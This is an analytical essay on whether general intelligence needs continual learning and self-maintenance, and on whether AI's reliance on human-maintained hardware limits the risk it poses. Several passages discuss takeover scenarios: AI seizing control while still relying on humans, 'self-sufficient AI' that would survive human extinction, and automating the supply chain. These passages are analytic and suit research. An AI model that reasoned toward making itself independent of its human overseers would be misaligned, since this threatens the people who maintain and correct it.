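# General intelligence, lifelong learning and AI's dependence on human-maintained hardware

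## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with general intelligence, which is competence at many kinds of task rather than just one, such as chess or translation. There is no agreed test for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications. The dispute today is mostly about large language models, which produce text, code and instructions to other software by predicting how a sequence continues. These models do well at so many kinds of task that some commentators think AGI has more or less arrived.

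Other writers think the range of tasks a system can do is the wrong test of general intelligence. The strongest form of their argument starts with a nurse who moves to another country. She learns a language, an unfamiliar list of drugs and the habits of a new ward without anyone assembling a dataset for her, and she keeps most of what she knew before. She also belongs to a species that feeds itself, heals, and repairs the things it depends on. A language model does none of this. Engineers chose its training material, ran the training and then stopped it, and its chips will eventually fail unless people power, cool and replace them. On this view, the model is at best a very good recording of an intelligence that other creatures have. It also cannot be an extreme threat to the people who maintain it, because it would stop running soon after they were gone.

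### Three claims in one

That argument runs together three claims, which need different evidence.

The definitional claim is that general intelligence requires open-ended learning and self-maintenance (a system's repair and replacement of its own parts). Ben Goertzel, of the AI company SingularityNET, has a "robot college student test" that covers the learning half, which a machine passes if it could go through college. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* reports that language models fail this test because their knowledge is frozen once training ends. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has offered the definition closest to the self-maintenance half. According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, he considers an AI to be an AGI if it could carry on civilization by itself, in robot bodies, after all humans suddenly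 disappeared.

The learning claim is that machines cannot match brains at learning. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, contrast AI models with children, who learn and act from birth and switch freely between watching, trying, asking and imagining. They write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*". They also propose a design for machines that would learn on their own, so their paper supports the claim that machines do not match brains at learning, but not the claim that they cannot.

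The dependence claim is that an AI that relies on human-maintained hardware is only a limited threat. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot maintain themselves without human inputs, and that a superintelligent one would presumably recognize this and would therefore seek to preserve humanity. A blunter version in Discover is that an AI that launched the world's nuclear weapons would destroy the infrastructure that powers it.

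None of these claims entails another. If the definitional claim is true, a model in a data centre run by people does not count as generally intelligent, but we cannot infer from that how much harm it can do. Richards and colleagues allow that AI systems could cause the deaths of millions, and they think flawed, not very intelligent systems are the likelier cause. Their example is the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, a tape holding a list of conditions under which the bombs go off. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines AGI separately from AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and AI that can sustain itself indefinitely, and says these may arrive before or after AGI. A system could also satisfy Richards and colleagues' definition and threaten nobody. An example would be a colony of robots on the far side of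 the Moon that learns whatever its upkeep demands, mines its own metal, makes its own chips and has no further aim.

The learning claim is just as easy to separate from the question of who maintains the hardware. A patient on a ventilator can learn a new card game while a hospital keeps her alive, and a machine could likewise match a brain's learning while people staffed its power station. The dependence claim may be false even of systems that are wholly dependent. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI futures in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while relying on humans for key physical tasks.

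Further premises can link the claims, and much of the real disagreement is about those premises. One is that nobody can run mines and chip factories for long without learning on the job. Cotra makes roughly this point when she says that AIs living without humans would have to keep finding new materials and power sources, and eventually discover new science. If she is right, the learning claim supports the dependence claim, since machines that could not learn as people do would stay dependent. Another premise is that a dependent AI would act on its dependence. That is plausible for a system that plans ahead and has some stake in continuing to run, but dependence would not restrain the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which follows instructions stored on tape.

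### How developers train a language model, and why they then stop

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the output of one unit affects the next. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and a large model has billions of them. Everything the network has learned in training is stored in these numbers.

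They start out random. The training program feeds in a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and computes an error, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the passage is "the capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.8 it would be about 0.2. The program then calculates, for every weight at once, which way to shift it so that the loss falls, and takes a small step:

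new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The learning rate, η, is a small number that the engineers choose. Through these steps, repeated over an enormous quantity of text, the network acquires grammar, facts and a fair amount of what looks like reasoning. Developers then usually train the same weights further on narrower material. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, the training signal comes from people's ratings of answers. Dupoux and colleagues describe the whole process as an assembly line of research engineers and data scientists, who collect and curate different data for each stage.

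Once the developer releases the model, its weights are normally frozen, so a user who tells it that an answer was wrong does not change them.

Models usually stop learning after release partly because new training tends to overwrite what earlier training stored, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Learning from the public is also risky. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, points out that if every piece of user feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. A third reason, which outsiders tend to overlook, is bureaucratic. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies lost certification as the main drawback of learning after release, ahead of computing time. A released model gathers a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, outside approval. These all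 refer to one exact set of numbers, so if the numbers change, the paperwork no longer describes the model in use. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi made the same point about safety tests when she spoke at Davos.

So freezing a model is a choice about how to run a product, and some developers choose otherwise. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on the suggestions that users accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. For Composer, its coding model, Cursor describes a new version every five hours. Yet Inductive Bias' *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* says that nobody yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale. The two accounts are consistent only if a five-hour loop through a company's servers does not count as "true online" updating. That seems a fair reading, because the learning happens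 in Cursor's training system and users then get a new copy.

Researchers have gone further than products. Google Research has published a method that uses a scheduled offline phase, which its inventors call sleep, to move what a model has learned during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats it as a design that may or may not be released. In a preprint of November 2026, a model edited some of its own 27 billion weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate. This falls short of continual learning, which means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time while keeping the old ones.

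### What a model can pick up without changing its weights

The context window is the text that a language model can take into account at one time, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any pasted documents. Some windows now hold one to two million tokens, and Transformer equates two million with about 25 novels. Material in the window can improve performance a great deal. For example, a model given a page of rules and examples for an unfamiliar notation may then use the notation correctly. This is called in-context learning. The model improves within one session, but its weights don't change, and the improvement is lost when the session ends. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls the "learning" in the phrase a misnomer, arguing that people ordinarily take learning to mean a permanent update of the system.

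*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training a model on facts with supplying them in the prompt. The experimenters train a model on 20 facts, one after another. They then ask questions without showing the text of the facts, so any correct answer must come from the altered weights. For comparison, they give the original model, with its weights unchanged, the relevant fact in the prompt beside the question.

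External memory lets what a model learns through its prompt last beyond one session, by storing notes, tools and files that the model writes and later sessions can read. An assistant that seems to recall a user from last month is usually drawing on a stored record, which software copies into the context window when it looks relevant. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. The comparison may undersell the method. In *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026), a model learns to sort items into categories that keep arriving, without any change to its weights. After each step, the experimenters store a few labelled examples of every new category, and the model uses the growing store as its context.

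Whether that system learns depends on what we count as part of it. The weights have not changed, but the weights and the store together can do things on Friday that they could not do on Monday. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, takes the wider view and counts any method that writes information back into the system, through weights or another writable state, as long as it affects later behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues take the narrower view. They call heavy use of long context windows a "contortion" that makes up for missing long-term memory, and say that it fails on tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated context. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "learning", but the claim about those longer tasks is a prediction that tests can settle.

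### From the mine to the running chip

All of this, including the weights and notes, exists on physical infrastructure. The supply chain begins at mines, including the few that yield quartz pure enough for semiconductor work. Factories turn the raw material into silicon wafers, and chip plants etch circuits into them using lithography machines, which print patterns with light. Other plants package the chips and mount them in servers with memory, power supplies and cooling equipment. Builders put up the data centres, utilities build and run the power plants and the grid, and crews lay the cables that connect sites, some of them under oceans. Ships and lorries move goods between these stages under a great many contracts. Each stage also needs its own machines, and other factories make their spare parts. Once a data centre is running, technicians must replace components as they wear out. Richards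 and colleagues list much the same requirements and conclude that a superintelligent AI might find humans superfluous only if all of them, including logistics, were fully automated. Cotra calls AI that has reached that point "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems and infrastructure that could survive and multiply if every human died.

### Being intelligent, becoming intelligent, and acting without help

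The word "requires" can mean several things in the claim that intelligence requires learning or a self-maintaining body. A surgeon needed years of study and practice to become one. She needs the skill she gained from those years to be one now, but she could remove an appendix tonight even if she never learned anything again. She also needs electricity, clean instruments and a team to operate, and nobody considers her less skilled because of that.

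A requirement for being intelligent is something a system must have at a given time to count as intelligent then. A requirement for becoming intelligent is something the system must have had to reach that point. A requirement for acting without human help is something the system needs to keep running and perform its tasks once people withdraw.

Whether general intelligence requires the ability to keep learning depends on how it is defined. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines it as the capacity to acquire and deploy competencies in any domain. Under that definition, a system that can't learn anything new is not generally intelligent, however much it already knows. If general intelligence means only competence across many tasks, a system has to learn to become intelligent, but training has already met that requirement.

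Self-maintenance seems necessary for acting without help, and some theorists of living systems claim it is also necessary for becoming intelligent, or even for being intelligent. They need an argument for this claim. Every known general intelligence grew up in a self-maintaining body, but that is weak evidence because, as Bakshi says, the field works from a sample of one. Bakshi proposes keeping a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it, and dropping whatever humans merely happen to have. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) makes a related distinction between a system's cognitive endowment, such as knowledge, reasoning and memory, and its deployed autonomy, which includes its use of tools and its means of acting on the physical world.

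Acting without help requires both ability and opportunity. Cotra points out that an AI might be able to run power plants through robots while people still did that work. If everyone then died, the AI might struggle to build and deploy the robots in time. AI therefore depends on people today partly because of who currently does which job, and companies can change that faster than anyone can invent a new kind of mind.

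The table lists the kinds of evidence in the order they appear below. Most bear directly on one or two of the claims, and bear on the others only if we add a premise like those above.

| Kind of evidence | Claim it bears on | Sense of "requires" at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and conceptual argument | Definitional | Being |
| Theories of living systems | Definitional | Being, becoming |
| Studies of brains and of people with memory loss | Learning, definitional | Being, becoming |
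| Experiments on networks that keep training | Learning | Becoming; also being, if the definition includes learning |
| Tests of models with frozen weights | Learning | Being |
| Records of how people keep AI hardware running | Dependence | Acting without help |
| Robot trials and designs for self-building machines | Dependence, definitional | Acting without help |
| Scenario analyses | Dependence | Acting without help |
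| Forecasts and expert surveys | Learning, dependence | Becoming, acting without help |

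## Definitions of general intelligence and what each requires

Bakshi's view that a system unable to learn anything new cannot be generally intelligent is close to what the term AGI first meant. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud introduced the term in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any operation that needs intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently came up with the term in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a 2007 book, which described systems that can learn to handle problems unknown to them when they were built.

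Taken literally, that condition excludes any system that stops learning when its makers finish it. Later writers often dropped or altered it, and a few replaced it with survival. To judge the definitional claim, we need to know whether a system could meet a given definition without learning after training, and whether it could do so while people maintained its hardware.

### Doing people's work

OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Planned Obsolescence, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not require learning, so a model with frozen weights would qualify if it did most paid work better than people do.

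It is unclear whether a frozen model could do that. Cotra thinks AI agents do worse on long, open-ended projects, even while they beat experts at one-shot tasks, because they lag behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She raised this in January 2026, after the commentator Dean Ball claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not yet manage a vending machine at a profit. They disagreed about what the model could do, and the charter's wording allows either of them to be right about learning.

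The charter does not require self-maintenance either. Plenty of valuable work consists of keeping machinery running, but a system could skip it and still outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". No living person would meet the definition, because no individual outperforms humans at most of that work. That may not matter for a company's target, but it makes the charter a poor guide to what we mean when we call people intelligent.

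### Learning new things

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published the best-known formal definition in 2007. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe it in words as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

and the sum runs over every environment μ in a very large set. Here π is the agent, which is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action. An environment is a program that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The set contains every such program that a computer could run and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and Υ(π), the sum, is its intelligence.

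K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment μ. The sum weights each environment by 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler environments count more. An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, which is 128 times the weight of one with a 10-bit description (1/1,024). No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the sum exactly or use the definition as a test.

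An agent must learn in order to score well, because nobody tells it which environment it is in. Suppose there are just two environments, weighted equally. Each is a machine with two levers that allows ten pulls, and each successful pull gives a reward of 0.1. Only the left lever gives rewards in the first environment, and only the right lever does in the second. An agent that always pulls left scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second. An agent that starts with the left lever and switches after a failure scores 1 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

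But the formula doesn't refer to weights. A frozen model could follow the switching strategy as long as it still had the record of its earlier pulls, though it would do badly in an environment that ran longer than its record could cover. The formula also leaves out self-maintenance. The agent and the environment only exchange signals, so nothing in the environment can wear out the machine that computes the agent's next move.

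François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzle tests, defined intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given the knowledge it started with, the experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from earlier ones. He objected to treating skill itself as intelligence because a developer can produce skill at any one task with enough built-in knowledge or practice data. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at Go, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent on this definition. Chollet therefore measures only learning, but a system can learn without changing its weights, and developers can enter frozen models in ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the tests. A system's score does not depend on who maintains its hardware.

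### Matching a list of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. For the details they turn to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up over a century by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. They take ten abilities from it, make each worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and require 100%. These are their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025):

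| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

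Long-term memory storage includes remembering the gist of a film, recalling when and where something happened, and sticking to a user's corrections without being reminded. A model that lacked this ability but was perfect at everything else would score 90% and would not be AGI, so this definition requires learning after training. It does not require self-maintenance. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators.

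The zeros are scores for models from 2023 and 2025, not for later assistants with better memory features. The blog post *Continual Learning* notes that the paper gives little detail about how to score individual abilities. It also distinguishes storage from continual learning. A system that recorded everything and could look it all up would have made real progress on storage, but it would not yet be refining its understanding or generalizing from what it had stored. A model could therefore earn the missing 10% by storing and retrieving information well, and still fall short of what some people mean by learning.

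The total also depends on the kind of average. *Continual Learning* mentions a critique by Fourati (2025), who proposes a score based on the generalized mean. To calculate that mean, you raise each score to a power p, average the results, and take the p-th root. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and smaller values of p penalize weak abilities more. If we express each ability's score as a fraction of its maximum and set p at 0.5, GPT-5 falls from 57% to about 49% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 15%. As p approaches zero, a zero in any one ability brings the total to zero, so GPT-5 does no better than GPT-4. The appropriate average depends on how far strength in one ability can make up for the lack of another, which we can't learn from a definition.

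Burnell and colleagues published a different list in March 2026, based on work done at Google DeepMind. Their ten faculties are perception, generation (of text, speech and action), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They define learning as acquiring knowledge or skill, and memory as retaining it. They write that many current systems learn only during training or within the context window, and that a robust system should be able to learn new things and retain them over time. They say a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

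They want to compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and to judge each system by what it accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. They assess the whole system, including its built-in tools, which would let a frozen model use notes. They admit the awkward implication that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. A history quiz also no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. Their remedy is to give the human participants the same tools. They publish no scores for real systems, and they list learning among the areas that existing benchmarks cover poorly, so their learning requirement is still hard to check. Their list includes controlling a body or robot, under generation, but not repairing one.

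### Surviving without people

Buterin defines AGI quite differently, as AI that could carry on civilization by itself after people vanished. He admits that this would be very difficult to measure, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*. He defends the definition as the intuition behind the distinction many people draw between the AI they are used to and AGI. In Coinlive's version of his post, the distinction is between a tool that constantly relies on human input and a self-sufficient form of life.

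Tivy (2023) draws a similar contrast in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*. He observes that all existing software relies on people and would collapse if their culture did. He describes an AGI as an agent that would form its own view of the world, reprogram itself, plan, and defend itself against adversaries. It could go on to staff and defend a whole robotic industrial base, but Tivy does not require an agent to have one to count as an AGI.

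Cotra proposes self-sufficient AI as a clearer thing to forecast than "AGI", a term she finds so vague that she tries to avoid it. She has put dates on this milestone, but she does not offer it as a definition of intelligence. In Buterin's scenario, AI is given robot bodies, whereas Cotra counts only the robots, factories and power plants that exist when the people die. She expects a confusing period in which humans still do odd jobs and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

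Buterin's and Cotra's definitions both explicitly require self-maintenance. They also implicitly require learning, because a civilization that lasts will run into problems its builders did not foresee.

Survival is too strict a standard for an individual mind, though. A surgeon who was the last person on Earth could not keep her hospital lit for long, let alone carry on civilization. Humanity can do both because billions of people divide up the work. The argument about the nurse in the previous section made an unstated switch from what she could learn to what her species could maintain. A single model in a data centre and a single nurse both depend on others. The large difference is at the level of populations, where humanity has an industrial base and AI as a whole does not.

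### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment published in Nature in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answer yes. Their combined expertise covers philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. They start from a common informal definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

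Their method is to treat a machine as we treat a stranger. We do not look inside people's heads before we credit them with general intelligence. We watch what they do and listen to what they say, and the evidence adds up without any single decisive test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes how they sort this evidence into tiers:

- The Turing-test tier calls for basic literacy and adequate conversation.
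- The expert tier calls for gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier calls for revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make.

They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is enough for general intelligence because we do not require people to make revolutionary discoveries. Johnson also cites other researchers at San Diego, who found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

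Chen and colleagues also list things that general intelligence does not need, including perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike design and a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the same goes for a brain in a vat. Their real-life example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and whose physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

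Two commenters at Daily Nous found weak points in this. Daniel Story noted that the definition covers the tasks a human can do, some of which involve moving about in the physical world, so the radio alien might be intelligent and still not fit it. Will Conner objected that Hawking was an embodied human being with goals of his own, and so nothing like a brain in a vat. As he understands the case for embodiment, serious experts think general intelligence needs feedback from an environment and the ability to adapt to it, not a human body.

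I think Conner is right about embodiment, but the Hawking case works better against a requirement that Chen and colleagues were not mainly discussing.

They are asking about bodies, whereas the definitional claim is about upkeep. Hawking depended on carers and on equipment that other people repaired, and nobody thought less of his physics for it. Evidently, a mind can be generally intelligent while relying on others for its maintenance. His case doesn't show whether such a mind could have developed without a living body. Nor does it show that a model that has stopped learning can be generally intelligent, because Hawking went on learning for decades.

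Critics say that children pick up concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. In the passage that Daily Nous quotes, Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is a fair point about how a system became skilled, and it contradicts Chollet, who would count the faster learner as more intelligent. But it doesn't answer the objection that a model's weights stop changing, because both chess masters can still study a new opening and remember it a year later.

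### Replies to Chen and colleagues

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims made for language models, replied to Chen and colleagues in Nature with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. In the longer version of the reply, the three accuse Chen's group of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. They argue that high benchmark scores are weak evidence of such competence because developers can train for the tests. Marcus also signed the Hendrycks checklist, on which GPT-5 scored just over 50%.

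They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them, yet few would credit the birds with abstract reasoning. In a more recent study they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

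The news study is the better evidence of the two, but it does not quite support the conclusion Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw from it. Overconfidence is a behaviour, and a test that scored confidence as well as answers would have detected it. The study is therefore evidence against the particular tests that Chen and colleagues rely on, and much weaker evidence against judging intelligence by behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and need people to set up and correct their work. Those claims are about the models of early 2026 and need rechecking with each new generation.

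In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) criticises the comparison with strangers. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain what language models do by the statistical prediction of the next token. To establish that a model has general intelligence, he says, we would need behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully explain. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, his Italian account of the letter, he adds that such a system is complex but not mysterious, because we know its design and training objective.

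His standard looks impossible to meet, since any machine's mechanism will account for what it does. Strangely, it would also require us to stop calling one another intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing a training objective also explains less than Vannacci suggests. Knowing that natural selection favours reproduction, for example, does not tell us how anyone proves a theorem. Bergen, one of the four Comment writers, says in Johnson's article that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

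The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more careful version of the objection at Daily Nous. He argues that a big enough look-up table could in principle correctly answer any typed question, but nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviour is therefore only evidence of intelligence, and we should weigh it with everything else we know, including how the thing came to exist. Similarly, he says, a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a grocery grew on a tree, but not if you know that someone has been filling shops with convincing fakes.

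Maudlin's table is also a problem for some definitions based on learning. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a rule that maps histories to actions, so a table with an entry for every possible history is an agent. It could behave exactly like a learner, switching levers after a failed pull, and earn the same score. Chollet's definition handles the table better because it measures skill acquisition, and the table had all its skill from the start.

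Other philosophers doubted that the question has one answer. At Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that they had had it for more than two years, while another commenter asked which entity is supposed to be intelligent, since nothing in nature separates one conversation with a model from another, or one version from the next. The blog post *Turing cycles* says human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so current AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

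### Whether human intelligence is general

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nobody does, which they call coherent but too far from most discussion of AI. Yann LeCun holds a similar view. He had said in a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that human intelligence is "quite specialized", so he prefers the term advanced machine intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he used that phrase about the concept on the podcast The Information Bottleneck in late 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and accused him of a category error.

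LeCun is right that no brain is general if "general" means able to learn anything at all, but Hassabis has the stronger case if it means able to learn a very wide range of the regularities found in the world, as people clearly can. For example, a ten-by-ten grid of black or white squares can form 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30. If a rule sorts those patterns into two piles at random, the only way to learn it is to memorize the pile for every pattern, and no brain could store a list that long. People can learn a rule like "more black than white" because it has a regularity they can use. The claim that a machine must "keep learning anything, as a brain does" is therefore reasonable only if "anything" means a wide range of such regularities.

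Hassabis and LeCun were much closer on current models. At Davos in January 2026, both said that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis described today's systems as "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). LeCun has since described intelligence in terms similar to Chollet's. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he considers it the ability to solve new problems without prior training, not accumulated knowledge or skills.

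### Three test cases

The table gives the result for each definition.

| Definition | Learning after training? | Self-maintenance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not in the wording, though much work may need it | No |
| Goertzel's 2007 book | Yes | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, within each environment; weights may stay frozen | No |
| Chollet | Yes; weights may stay frozen | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, for a tenth of the score | No |
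| Burnell and colleagues | Yes; tools count as part of the system | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No, since they count current models | No |
| Buterin | In effect | Yes |
| Cotra (a milestone, not a definition of intelligence) | In effect | Yes, including making copies |

Almost everyone would say that a woman on life support whose mind is intact is generally intelligent, and she meets the learning definitions. The survival definitions exclude her, as they exclude every individual. She might also fail the Hendrycks checklist. Although it leaves out motor skills, its speed tests include moving a pointer, and its hearing tests include speaking in a voice that does not sound robotic. Hawking would have lost marks on both. This is a reason to treat the 100% threshold loosely, and it supports Chen and colleagues' point that a checklist can include things humans merely happen to have.

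A frozen model that keeps notes is harder to judge. If the notes count as part of the system, it can meet Legg and Hutter's definition or that of Burnell and colleagues as far as the notes allow. We face a similar choice with a person who has amnesia and relies on a diary, and few of us would say that person lacks general intelligence. So a definition that excludes the model just because its memory is on a disk needs a further reason. A better reason would be that the notes don't work well enough as memory, for example because the model can look up a correction but keeps making the same kind of mistake.

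A bacterium, by contrast, repairs itself, finds energy and reproduces without anyone's help, but it cannot reason. Every definition of general intelligence in the table excludes it, including Buterin's, because it cannot run a civilization. It can survive and multiply, as Cotra requires of an AI population, and she imagines that such a population might eventually run on microscopic machines resembling bacteria. Self-maintenance is therefore not sufficient for general intelligence. The case of the woman on life support suggests that it is not necessary either, at least for the whole organism, although a defender of the requirement can answer that her cells are still maintaining themselves.

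Cases like these can show that a definition is inconsistent, or that it implies judgments about people that we would never accept. Requiring an individual mind to maintain its own infrastructure does badly on both counts, while requiring some ability to keep learning does much better. But we can't use these cases to predict what machines will do. Under Chollet's definition, a frozen model might not count as AGI, yet it would be no worse at writing software or planning a cyberattack. Calling it AGI also wouldn't make it any better at repairing a power station.

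## Theories that tie intelligence to keeping oneself alive

The woman on life support has cells that maintain themselves, but this supports the definitional claim only if cellular self-maintenance is related to thinking. Some biologists and philosophers have argued for about fifty years that it is, and their theories are the most developed case for the claim.

### How a living cell makes itself

In 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "production", to describe the chemistry by which living cells maintain themselves.

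A bacterium absorbs sugar through its membrane. Enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, break the sugar down, and the cell uses the energy and the fragments to build new molecules, including fats for the membrane and enzymes to replace worn-out ones. The membrane holds the enzymes together. If it burst, they would drift apart and the reactions would stop. So the reactions make the enzymes and the membrane that they depend on. The material in the cell keeps changing, but the pattern in which the processes produce one another lasts.

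An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the parts and the boundary that keep the network going. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars and not car factories. A virus is not autopoietic either, because it can reproduce only inside a living cell, even though it has its own coat and genes. Like the car factory, a data centre does not make its own parts. Its chips run a model that produces text, but neither the model nor the text makes chips.

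### Having something at stake

Varela later worked with the philosopher Evan Thompson on enactivism, which treats thinking as part of what an organism does to stay alive in its surroundings. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has developed it since. Their argument starts from the fact that a cell falls apart if it stops working, whereas a stone goes on existing if nothing happens to it. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whatever anyone else thinks of them. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it.

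In a 2005 paper, Di Paolo pointed out that self-production alone doesn't make one living state better for a system than another, because a system that merely produces itself is either alive or dead. He added a second condition, adaptivity, which requires the system to detect when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and to act in time. A bacterium that changes direction when sugar becomes scarcer meets this condition.

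Enactivists conclude that only a system of this kind has goals and judgement of its own. A thermostat's target temperature is really the householder's goal, and the thermostat loses nothing if the room freezes. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and that algorithms do neither. He gives a shorter version in The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*, where he says that living beings must keep regenerating themselves and must judge what is important for staying alive. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, likewise describe organisms as able to generate their own rules. The physiologist Denis Noble, in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, puts more weight on chance. He compares choice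 in living things to poker rather than chess, and thinks a machine could be a real agent only if it reproduced the controlled way organisms use randomness, from molecules upwards.

The enactive argument is convincing about cells. It explains why things can go well or badly for a bacterium but not for a pebble, without assuming that the bacterium has feelings. The part about machines needs more support. Even if self-maintenance gives a system its own goals, something else might do so too, and having its own goals would not by itself show that the system is intelligent.

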